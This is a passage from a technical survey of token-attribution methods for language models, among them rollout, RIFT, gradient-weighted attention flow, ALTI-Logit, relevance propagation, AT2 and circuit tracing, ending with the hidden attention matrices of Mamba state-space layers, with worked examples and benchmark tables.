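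| Model | Fixed half, 256 tokens | Measured share, 256 tokens | Fixed half, 2,048 tokens | Measured share, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

For BLOOM-7B1, measuring the share made almost no difference at 2,048 tokens. This model uses ALiBi and has only 30 layers, so its rollout probably has too few layers to carry most of the weight back to the start of a long text. The gap remained large in BLOOM-176B, which has 70 layers, and in the Qwen models.

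Herasimchyk and colleagues also multiplied everything that attention adds by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models, and used rollout to predict whether the influence of the first and last 26 positions would rise or fall. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted, perhaps because later layers adjusted to the altered vectors. This experiment is better evidence for the role of λ than a matching curve, since a different mechanism could produce a similar curve.

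### Following only the best route

Measuring the residual share corrects the weight of each route, but the map still sums over all routes, as in rollout. RIFT, the method of Jin and colleagues, instead scores each token by its single best route. It uses the same graph as rollout and attention flow, including the fixed share of one half for the residual stream.

An edge of weight c again has resistance 1/c. A route's resistance is the sum of its edges' resistances, and a token's score is 1 divided by the lowest resistance of any route from it to the answer position. If every edge has weight c, every route has resistance L/c, so every token gets the same score, c/L, whatever its position.

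The algorithm finds the best routes for all tokens at once by working backwards from the last layer. Let B_ℓ(j) be the lowest resistance from position j after layer ℓ to the answer position t at the top. The starting values are B_L(t) = 0 and infinity for every other position. For each lower layer, the algorithm computes

B_(ℓ−1)(j) = min over i ≥ j of [1/c_ℓ(i, j) + B_ℓ(i)].

The best route from j is one edge to some position i followed by the best route from i. The score of token s is 1/B₀(s). The amount of computation grows with the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens.

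In the three-token example, the last layer gives resistances of 1/0.25 = 4, 1/0.15 = 6.67 and 1/0.6 = 1.67 from positions 1, 2 and 3. With the first layer added, token 1 has three possible routes. Staying at position 1 gives a total of 1 + 4 = 5, going through position 2 gives 3.33 + 6.67 = 10, and moving to position 3 immediately gives 4 + 1.67 = 5.67. The lowest total is 5, so the score is 1/5 = 0.20. Token 2's lowest total is 1.43 + 6.67 = 8.10, which gives a score of 0.12. Token 3 has only one route, with a resistance of 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.33 and a score of 0.30.

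| Score for position 3 | Routes used | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | all | 0.445 | 0.195 | 0.360 |
| Maximum flow | all | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Effective conductance | all | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| RIFT | best one | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Widest path | best one | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The top token changes from token 1 to token 3. The widest path, which scores a route by its weakest edge alone, also ranks token 3 first. Token 1 ranks first in the upper three rows only because those rows sum the scores of its routes.

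Position still affects RIFT somewhat. With five identical layers, its scores are 0.125, 0.081 and 0.120, and token 1 moves slightly ahead. The mask gives position 1 a weight of 1 on itself, so staying there adds a resistance of 1 per layer, compared with 1.67 at position 3. An attention sink would also score higher for this reason, and because other positions give it large weights.

### Testing the scores on single prompts

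Jin and colleagues first expected effective resistance to predict which tokens matter, but it failed in an exploratory round, where the path of least resistance did much better. They then froze the code, sample sizes and success criterion before measuring anything on new prompts, so they are unlikely to have picked RIFT because it happened to suit the final test.

The final test used 576 new prompts and four models: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B. In 448 of the prompts, the model had to look up a letter among records such as "river: M", with filler prose around or between them. Some needed one lookup, some needed two, and in others a key appeared twice and the model had to give its first value. The other 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset, each with a one-word answer.

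In each prompt they chose 12 tokens, including the ones that led to the answer, similar but irrelevant ones and filler. They measured each token's effect with their replacement test, which averages the sizes of the changes from two random substitutes. For the lookup tasks, the change was how far the score of the correct letter moved relative to a letter that never appeared as a value. For SQuAD, it was the change in the log-probability of the answer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the 12 effects and averaged it over prompts:

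| Task | Prompts | Closeness to the answer position | Rollout | Attention flow | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup | 283 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Two lookups | 34 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| SQuAD | 128 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

Across the nine combinations of model and prompt type, RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. It beat closeness, rollout and attention flow in all 27 planned comparisons. The effects are noisy, since those of two random replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT predicted the effect of a single replacement 77% to 96% as well as a second replacement did.

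In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest, an order that could be produced from their positions alone, without any attention weights. The measured effects had almost no relation to position, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.12 across the nine combinations. In the tasks with two lookups, the relevant records came just before the question, so ranking tokens by closeness to the question did well, and attention flow did equally badly because it favoured the earliest tokens. Flow depended somewhat less on position in the Llama model, but its correlation with closeness was still between −0.67 and −0.55. Rollout's correlation with closeness was between −0.91 and −0.54 across all the models.

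Most of RIFT's success on the lookup tasks comes from separating the relevant records from everything else. A score that used knowledge of the correct answer to mark the tokens in those records reached 0.65 to 0.70, outperforming RIFT. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, though their effects were small and hard to measure. On the SQuAD questions, RIFT outperformed a similar score that marked the answer word and the nearby words from the question, and it ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts.

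Using one route seems to matter more than the exact resistance formula. The widest path was statistically tied with RIFT in four of the nine combinations and trailed by 0.04 to 0.06 in the others. Even scoring each token by the largest attention weight it received from the answer position in any layer came within 0.20 of RIFT in all nine. These small gaps are not surprising, because the best route from the answer token made a single jump in 94% to 100% of prompts. The information stayed at its own position for some layers, then moved directly to the answer position and stayed there. On the lookup tasks, 87% of the Qwen3 jumps occurred at layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves the answer there, but they did not intervene on the layer to test this.

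It is not obvious why ignoring most routes should help, because if the attention weights are fixed and every vector passes through unchanged, a token's influence is the sum over all its routes, which is what rollout computes. Jin and colleagues hypothesise that content travels through a few strong connections, such as heads that specialise in retrieval, while the many weak routes mostly add a position effect. Rollout also ignores cancellation between contributions. In RIFT, an edge with a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to a route's resistance, so a single weak edge greatly reduces the route's influence.

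The test covers a narrow range of uses. The longest prompt had 307 tokens, every answer was a single token, and no model had more than 4 billion parameters. The SQuAD prompts included only questions that the model answered correctly. The relevant words made up a larger part of the 12 tokens than they would of a whole prompt, and all scores measured influence on the last position. RIFT's advantage might shrink for long answers that combine many parts of a document, because a single route could miss much of the relevant text.

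### Matching the average but not the prompt

Herasimchyk and colleagues found that a version of rollout closely matched measured influence, but Jin and colleagues found that rollout ranked tokens poorly. Part of the difference comes from the residual share, which Jin and colleagues tested only at a fixed value of one half. The studies also made different comparisons, the first between average profiles over a whole corpus and the second between tokens within one prompt.

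Averaging influence over many texts removes most of the effect of content. The word that answers a question may be at position 40 in one text and position 190 in another, so averaging spreads its effect over many positions. The average profile mainly shows which positions tend to matter more than others. Suppose three tokens have influences of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 in one prompt and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in another. The average is 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35. A method that returns this average for every prompt has a distance of zero from the average profile. It ranks the tokens perfectly for the first prompt, but its Spearman correlation for the second is −0.5.

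The ALiBi models in the corpus test are a real example of this. To isolate the effect of architecture, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the queries and keys from the attention scores, leaving only the causal mask and the distance penalty, and averaged the residual shares over the corpus. The resulting rollout gives the same scores for every text of the same length, so it cannot identify an important word in any particular text. Yet for Falcon-RW-7B, its distance from the measured profile was only 0.02 to 0.05 at 256 tokens. For the RoPE models, they kept information about content but averaged that over the corpus too.

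Moving all the weight from one token to the next also changes the Wasserstein distance by only 1/255 in a 256-token text, even if the first token is the answer and the next is a comma. This makes the distance reasonable for comparing broad profiles but far too insensitive to position for finding a word.

A general U-shape is compatible with the weak link between position and effect in the replacement test. The U is highest at the very beginning and end of the input, and the 12 tokens came mainly from the records, paragraphs and filler in between. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, object more generally that rollout describes routing inside the model and does not measure a token's influence on the prediction. The corpus results weaken this objection for average profiles but not for individual prompts. Rollout with measured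 shares and each prompt's own attention matrices might rank tokens better than the standard version, because less of its total would go to the first token. Neither group tested this version against replacements within single prompts.

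## Tracing flow towards one predicted token

Rollout, attention flow and RIFT estimate how much of each token reaches a position. As Jin and colleagues note, these scores do not depend on which word the model predicts there. After "the key to the cabinets", each method gives the same map for "is" and "are", so the map cannot show which tokens favoured which verb.

The model's computation for the two words differs only in the last step. A word's score before the final softmax, its logit, is the dot product of the last vector with the word's output vector. In the earlier example, "key", "to" and "cabinets" contribute (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the output vector of "is" minus that of "are" is (1, −0.5). The dot products of the contributions with this difference are 2, −1 and −0.5, so "key" raises the logit of "is" relative to that of "are", the other two lower it, and the logit of "is"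 ends up 0.5 higher. For a pair of words whose output vectors differ by (0, 1), the same contributions give 0, 0 and 1, so only "cabinets" affects the difference between their logits.

### Attention times gradient

In a real model, many layers lie between most contributions and the output. The gradient takes these layers into account, at least for small changes. Let y be a logit or a loss. Its derivative with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which y changes when that weight alone changes, so

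A_ij · ∂y/∂A_ij

estimates how much y would fall if the weight dropped to zero. One forward and one backward pass give this product for every pair of positions in every head.

The product is a projected contribution in another form. Changing the weight changes the attention block's output at position i, so the derivative is the dot product of the source's projected value vector with g_i, the gradient of y with respect to that output. Multiplying by the weight turns the value vector into a contribution, and adding up the heads gives

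Σ_h A^h_ij · ∂y/∂A^h_ij = g_i · T_i(x_j),

where T_i(x_j) leaves out the residual stream. In the example, g_i is (1, −0.5), and the products are again 2, −1 and −0.5.

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf used gradients to draw a separate map for each of a classifier's classes. Their method works backwards from the chosen class to give every attention weight a relevance score. It multiplies each score by the weight's gradient and keeps only the positive products, so the map cannot show evidence against the class. It then combines the heads and layers much as rollout does. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the method outperformed attention-only baselines on image classifiers and a text task. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), Arras,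 Puri and colleagues object that the relevance scores do not add up correctly inside the attention layers and have to be rescaled, and that the calculation can be numerically unstable.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, used a simpler score on left-to-right models:

I_ℓ = |Σ_h A_h,ℓ ⊙ ∂L/∂A_h,ℓ|.

Here L is the task's loss, and the result is one map per layer. They wanted to know how a model learns from examples in its prompt, such as film reviews followed by the label "Positive" or "Negative". They gave GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, one example per class and averaged the scores over groups of connections. In the shallow layers, connections from the example texts to their label words scored high, and those from the label words to the last position scored low. In the deep layers, connections from the label words to the last position dominated. The label words seemed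 to collect information about the examples, which the model then used to label the new text.

An intervention supported the first half of this account. Stopping the label words from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed the model's output considerably. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to other words chosen at random, made little difference. The evidence for the second half is only correlational. In deep layers, the attention that the last position gave to each label word predicted the model's choice with an AUC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

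The formula takes an absolute value, so it does not show whether a connection helped or hurt the prediction. The gradient of the loss also shrinks when the model is already confident. Each map covers only one layer, so a strong connection from "Positive" does not show which words of the review supplied the information.

Generalized Attention Flow, the method of Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, traces such products back to the input with a maximum flow. The capacity of an edge is the average over heads of max(0, A_ij · ∂y/∂A_ij). An artificial source feeds all positions in the top layer, and an artificial target collects the flow from the input tokens, so a single calculation covers every token. To choose one of the many possible maximum flows, the method adds the penalty

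−μ Σ_e [log f_e + log(c_e − f_e)],

where f_e is the flow on edge e, c_e is its capacity and μ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as an edge becomes empty or full, and it makes the solution unique. A token's score is the flow that passes through it.

They compared the method with others on the masking test for classifiers, where a larger fall in probability is better. AttCAT combines attention weights with token vectors and their gradients. Integrated gradients averages gradients between a blank input and the real one, and partial LRP is an early form of relevance propagation:

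| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 0.399 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| AttCAT | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 |
| Partial LRP | 0.371 | 0.323 | 0.443 | 0.384 | 0.356 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| Flow, gradients only | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Flow, weights times gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

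Flow with weights times gradients came first on four datasets, though its lead was large only on IMDb. There the gradients accounted for nearly all of the gain, since flow with plain weights had scored 0.313. Part of the gain may come from restricting where the flow can start. When a classifier reads only one position, the top-layer weights of all other positions get zero gradient, which closes edges that plain weights leave open. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute the weaker result on Yelp to slang and typos but did not test this.

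The capacities include no term for the residual stream, and the running time grows with the length of the text. The tests covered only encoder models. In a left-to-right model, early tokens would still have more routes to the output, and nobody has shown that gradients offset this advantage.

### Adding up contributions to a logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, avoided gradients by splitting the logit itself. The last vector at the predicting position t is a sum of everything the layers have added there, so the logit of a word w is a sum as well:

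logit_w = x⁰_t · U_w + Σ_ℓ o^ℓ_t · U_w + Σ_ℓ Σ_j T^ℓ_t(x_j) · U_w.

U_w is the word's output vector, x⁰_t is the input token's vector, and o^ℓ_t is the output of layer ℓ's feed-forward network. The last term gives the amount that attention moved from each source position j into the logit in each layer.

By then, position j holds a mixture of input tokens. The method, ALTI-Logit, estimates the mixture by multiplying the ALTI matrices of the layers below, then divides position j's credit among the input tokens in the same proportions. In the method's worked example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the mixture at the first position and a quarter at the second, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Subtracting each input token's score for "are" from its score for "is" gives a map of the choice between the two words.

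Only the final step of this calculation depends on the predicted word. The mixture proportions are the same for every prediction, so "upon" gets half of the first position's credit even if the head used information at that position that came from another token. The calculation also credits feed-forward outputs to the predicting position without dividing them among the source tokens. If a head copies information from "key" and a feed-forward network uses it to raise the score of "is", "key" gets no credit for the network's contribution.

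On GPT-2 and similar models, ALTI-Logit identified the grammatically relevant word more reliably than gradients or deleting tokens did. A version without the mixture step did about as well, except when the relevant word was far from the prediction. Arras and colleagues found that the original scores for verb agreement were too low because the benchmark had counted the first subject in a sentence as correct even when the verb belonged to another subject. With the correct subjects, ALTI-Logit's score on the smallest GPT-2 model rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means that the subject always ranks first.

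### Working down from the prediction

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) extracts the routes that information took through the model as a small graph. A score for every token does not show these routes. The graph has separate nodes for each position after the attention block and after the feed-forward network. The algorithm starts at the final vector of the predicting position and keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold τ. It then does the same at each node it has reached, down to the input.

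An edge's importance is the ALTI score of the vector it brings to the node. This score measures how much closer the vector is to the node's total than the zero vector is, divided by the sum of that quantity over all incoming vectors. The method scores each head's contribution separately, then adds the scores of heads that connect the same two positions. The residual stream and the feed-forward output have their own edges.

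Finding information flow routes requires one forward pass. For a batch of 50 prompts on GPT-2 Small, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automatic method that replaces internal activations with those from a contrasting prompt. The prompts resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The routes contained most of the heads that earlier replacement experiments had linked to this task, along with heads that were active on almost any prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed these general heads by subtracting the results for prompts with three different names.

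In Llama 2-7B, the most important heads in their layers included those that draw mainly on the previous token and those that join the fragments of a word. Some heads that hardly mattered for ordinary English were important for code, other languages or addition. The study also found that the first full stop in a text often behaves like the marker at the start of the text. Nearly all attention and feed-forward outputs between the first and last few layers have little effect on the full stop's residual stream. This happened even with the full stop in "St. Thomas", which does not end a sentence.

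The search starts from a vector at the prediction and never uses the output vector of a particular word, so the graph for "is" is the same as the graph for "are". The threshold applies to each edge separately. With τ = 0.04, a chain of three edges with importance 0.05 each survives, although the product of their scores is only 0.000125. This may be one reason why, as *The Same But Different* (2024) observes, the method tends to find generic components and larger circuits than replacement experiments do. However, the method does not need a matching pair of prompts, so it works on any text.

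### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, sends the logit itself backwards through the model. At every layer, it divides the relevance of each output among the inputs that produced it, so the total stays equal to the logit apart from what bias terms absorb. For a linear layer with outputs z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij, input i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) R_j.

An input that contributes 3 to an output of 4 gets three quarters of the output's relevance. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9 to an output of 1, they get 10 and −9 times its relevance, so inputs that nearly cancel get large scores of opposite sign. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Activation functions pass relevance back unchanged, which is the backward equivalent of the straight line that DecompX uses.

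Attention needs an extra rule because a head multiplies a weight by a value and both depend on the input. An earlier version of LRP treats the weight as a constant and gives all the relevance to the value, whereas AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them. AttnLRP then passes the weight's half through the softmax by multiplying each attention score by its gradient, and from there to the queries and keys. A token can therefore receive relevance for attracting attention or directing it elsewhere, as well as for the content it supplied.

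One forward and one backward pass produce a signed score for every token and every neuron. Arras and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient software can do the calculation after small changes to the nonlinear layers, roughly 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original program. Each new type of layer still needs suitable rules. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), reduces the work of supplying them by applying rules to the record of operations that gradient software already keeps. It handles 15 models, including Mamba, without model-specific code.

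Arras and colleagues compared the methods on 29,000 real sentences by explaining the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. A good map should rank the verb's subject near the top. For each sentence they took 1 divided by the subject's rank, and then averaged:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
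| LRP, weights constant | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Length of gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit scored highest on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, both by wide margins. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the architectures have similar components. In their example heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave a lot of credit to the marker that opens the text, which may be one cause. If the marker ranks first, the subject can rank no higher than second, and the score for that sentence falls from 1 to 0.5. Whatever the cause, a method's good result on one model family is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

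A method can also rank the subject first without accurately predicting the effect of removing a token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared relevance scores with the change in output after removing one token. AttnLRP agreed with this measure less closely than a version that sends relevance only through the values. AttnLRP gives a weight and a value equal credit for their product, though nothing in the model requires an equal split. This rule makes AttnLRP more complete but may therefore make it less accurate.

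AttnLRP did far better than rollout in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which tested models of gene activity by perturbing the inputs in order of their scores. AttnLRP's faithfulness scores in the three reported comparisons were 1.28, 0.95 and 5.14, while rollout's were 0.02, 0.00 and 0.89. However, rollout is a weak baseline, and the inputs were genes rather than text.

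### Learning how far to trust each head

All the methods so far derive their scores from the model's equations. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead measured the effects of removing tokens and learned to predict them from attention weights. Their method, AT2, gives a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, the score

τ(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh a_ℓh(s).

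Here a_ℓh(s) is the attention from head h in layer ℓ to the source, averaged over the response tokens. The coefficient θ_ℓh can be negative and is the same for every text.

AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 examples. It runs each example 32 times, hiding each source token with probability one half, and records the probability of the model's original response. It then chooses the coefficients whose predictions correlate best with these results. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model, after which scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one forward pass. The usual alternative fits a separate linear model to each text and needs at least 32 passes per text for similar accuracy, so AT2 uses less compute in total, including training, after roughly 2,000 texts.

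AT2 consistently beat gradients and plain averages over heads, and performed about as well as separate linear models based on many removals. The tests covered answers that Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini based on documents, and answers that a reasoning model based on its own intermediate thoughts. Plain averages did very badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Its attention weights evidently contained the information, but averaging mixed the useful heads with the rest. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. On questions that needed two passages out of several, discarding the passages with low AT2 scores and asking again improved the answers.

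The coefficients show which heads predict an effect, but those heads may not cause it. A head can have a large coefficient because it attends to the same words as the heads that do cause the effect. AT2 also uses only direct attention from the response to the source, so it can miss a source whose information reached the response through another position. The model computes its attention before it picks the next token, so a one-word answer of "is" would get the same map as "are".

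### Why the head looked there

ALTI-Logit and information flow routes treat the attention pattern as a constant. AT2 takes the pattern as input, and attention times gradient estimates a weight's effect without tracing what produced the weight. These methods can show which content a head moved, but not why the head attended to the position that content came from. AttnLRP is a partial exception because it passes credit to queries and keys, but it merges this with the credit for content in a single score per token.

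The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) make the gap especially clear because they explain so much else. The team, at Anthropic, trained a second network to imitate a language model's feed-forward networks using features. A feature is a unit that is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "in an acronym". The nodes of a graph are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and error terms for what the features fail to reproduce. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight a_s · w_st, where a_s is the activity of s and w_st is the sum over all linear paths from s to t.

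The paths are linear because the method freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that pass. A feature's incoming edges then add up exactly to its input. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model, the graph's estimates of how features influence one another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

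But for some prompts, they judged the graphs essentially useless. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not that the model chose that word because it had followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the earlier "B" but doesn't show how the model identified the option beside it as correct.

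Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, both of which are linear in the residual stream once normalisation is fixed. If the stream at the receiving position is a sum of feature vectors u_a and the stream at the source is a sum of feature vectors v_b, the score becomes

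Σ_a Σ_b u_aᵀ W_QK v_b,

up to the usual scaling, where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions, so the method lists the largest. It also calculates how much each head contributed to an edge of the graph, which identifies the heads worth examining.

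In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one set of heads copied information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Later heads, at the second "Aunt", attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on about 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated when a few stopped attending.

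Another example used a prompt about whether a banana is yellow. The model's answer depended on information from the word "banana", and that information was not clearly different when "red" replaced "yellow" in the prompt. However, different heads carried it. One group attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another did so when the colour didn't match. Replacing some of the "yellow" signal in the queries with "red" moved the attention on "banana" from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A map that adds up the heads would miss this switch between groups, which determined the answer.

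The decomposition explains a score before the softmax, but the final weight also depends on the scores of other positions. A score of 2 gives a weight of 0.79 if two other tokens score 0, but only 0.33 if they also score 2. Finding out why a head ignored the alternatives still takes manual inspection. Kamath and colleagues left the role of word order in the "Aunt Sally" example for later. In the multiple-choice example, error terms hid how the model worked out which option was correct.

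In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write that we still lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. They look for a small number of interpretable directions in the space shared by queries and keys. A head's attention score is high when features of the query and the key align in these directions.

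## Mixing matrices hidden in state-space and linear recurrent layers

A state-space layer's state is a sum of what the tokens so far have added to it, so one can calculate how much of each token remains at any later position. These amounts are the entries of the layer's mixing matrix, which the layer itself never computes. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derived this matrix for Mamba.

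### Unrolling the recurrence

In Mamba, each component of the vectors, or channel, goes through its own recurrence. Let x_t be the channel's input at position t, y_t its output and h_t a state of N numbers. Then

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t, with y_t = C_t h_t.

The matrix A_t determines how much of the old state survives, the column B_t writes the new input into the state, and the row C_t reads the output from it. If the state starts at zero, the first three states are

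h_1 = B_1 x_1,
h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2,
h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3.

Each new step multiplies everything already in the state by one more A. Multiplying h_i by C_i gives the output as a weighted sum of the inputs, in which the weight of token j is

M_ij = C_i A_i A_(i−1) ⋯ A_(j+1) B_j.

The diagonal entries have no A factors, so M_ii = C_i B_i. Entries above the diagonal are zero because a later token has not yet entered the state.

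Take a state of a single number, with B and C equal to 1 everywhere, A_2 = 0.9 and A_3 = 0.5:

| Receiving position | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the inputs 2, −1 and 1, the recurrence gives the states 2, 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The last row of the matrix gives the same final state, since 0.9 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.4.

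In older state-space layers such as S4, the matrices A, B and C are the same at every position, so M_ij depends only on the distance between i and j, and the layer's map is the same for every text. Mamba computes B_t, C_t and a positive step size Δ_t from the current input. Its A_t is diagonal, with entries of the form exp(−λΔ_t), where λ is a learned positive number, and Mamba multiplies B_t by Δ_t before writing to the state. The step size controls how far a token replaces what the state already holds. With λ = 1, a step of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state and writes the new input with a factor of 0.1, while a step of 2 keeps about 14% and writes with a factor of 2.

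Multiplying the decays adds up the steps in the exponent, so a Mamba entry is

M_ij = Σ_m C_i[m] · exp(−λ_m(Δ_(j+1) + ⋯ + Δ_i)) · Δ_j B_j[m],

where m runs over the N numbers in the state. As Ali and colleagues point out, C_i acts like a query and Δ_j B_j like a key. The exponential between them has no counterpart in an attention score.

### How the entries differ from attention weights

B and C can contain negative numbers, and so can M. If one component of the state contributes 0.45 to an entry of M and another contributes −0.60, the entry is −0.15. A negative entry can still raise the output, because the input it multiplies can also be negative. For example, an entry of −0.15 times an input of −2 adds 0.3 to the output.

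The rows need not sum to one either. In the example they sum to 1, 1.9 and 1.95. Every entry in a row can also be tiny, so the layer can pass on almost nothing without needing an attention sink, a token that absorbs surplus weight. *Transformers are SSMs* mentions attention sinks as one of the problems that dropping the softmax may address. Rescaling each row to sum to one would remove the information carried by the absolute size of its entries.

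An attention score depends on two tokens, the receiving one and the source. In a state-space layer, M_ij also depends on every token in between, because each one sets a decay. Ali and colleagues illustrate this with a task that takes a string of zeros and ones and outputs, at each position, the length of the current run of ones. For 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 the correct outputs are 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. A recurrence solves the task if A_t equals the input x_t and B and C are 1, because each zero then clears the state. Ali and colleagues prove that a single attention head with one-dimensional queries, keys and values cannot solve the task.

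The last row of the matrix for this string is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The zero in the middle of the string has a weight of 1 but a value of 0, so it adds nothing to the final count of 2. Its only effect is to erase the two ones before it, which would otherwise raise the count to 4. This effect appears in the columns of those two ones, not in the zero's own column. In a real model, a token such as a paragraph break could do the same by clearing the state while writing little into it.

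The fixed size of the state also restricts the patterns that the matrix can contain. In the three-token example, position 2 gives tokens 1 and 2 weights of 0.9 and 1, and position 3 gives them 0.45 and 0.5. The ratio would stay the same at every later position, because a state of one number cannot store the two tokens separately. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state the general rule that, wherever the text is cut, the block of M with later positions as rows and earlier ones as columns has rank at most N. Later positions therefore have at most N independent ways of combining the earlier tokens. They also show that a state-space layer can reproduce the attention matrix of a given text exactly only if its state is at least as large as the highest rank of any such block in that matrix. For attention, this rank can grow with the length of the text.

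Ali and colleagues claim that one Mamba channel can express any function that one attention head can. Their proof uses a head with no softmax and one-dimensional keys. Every block of that head's mixing matrix then has rank at most one, so the claim does not extend to ordinary heads.

### From thousands of matrices to one picture

A transformer has one mixing matrix per head, but Mamba has one per channel. Ali and colleagues compare two small image models, which treat image patches as tokens. The transformer has 3 heads per layer and the Mamba model has 384 channels. Each channel's matrix is itself a sum of N matrices, one for each number in the state. With Mamba's usual state of 16 numbers, the Mamba model has 2,048 times as many matrices per layer as the transformer. These matrices are not independent, because all channels share the same B and C and differ only in their decays and step sizes.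 Still, there are too many to inspect one by one, and storing them takes a lot of memory. With 1,000 tokens and 5,000 channels, the channel matrices in one layer have about 2.5 billion non-zero entries.

To draw heatmaps, Ali and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled each matrix so its smallest entry became 0 and its largest became 1. For their relevance scores, they averaged the signed matrices over channels.

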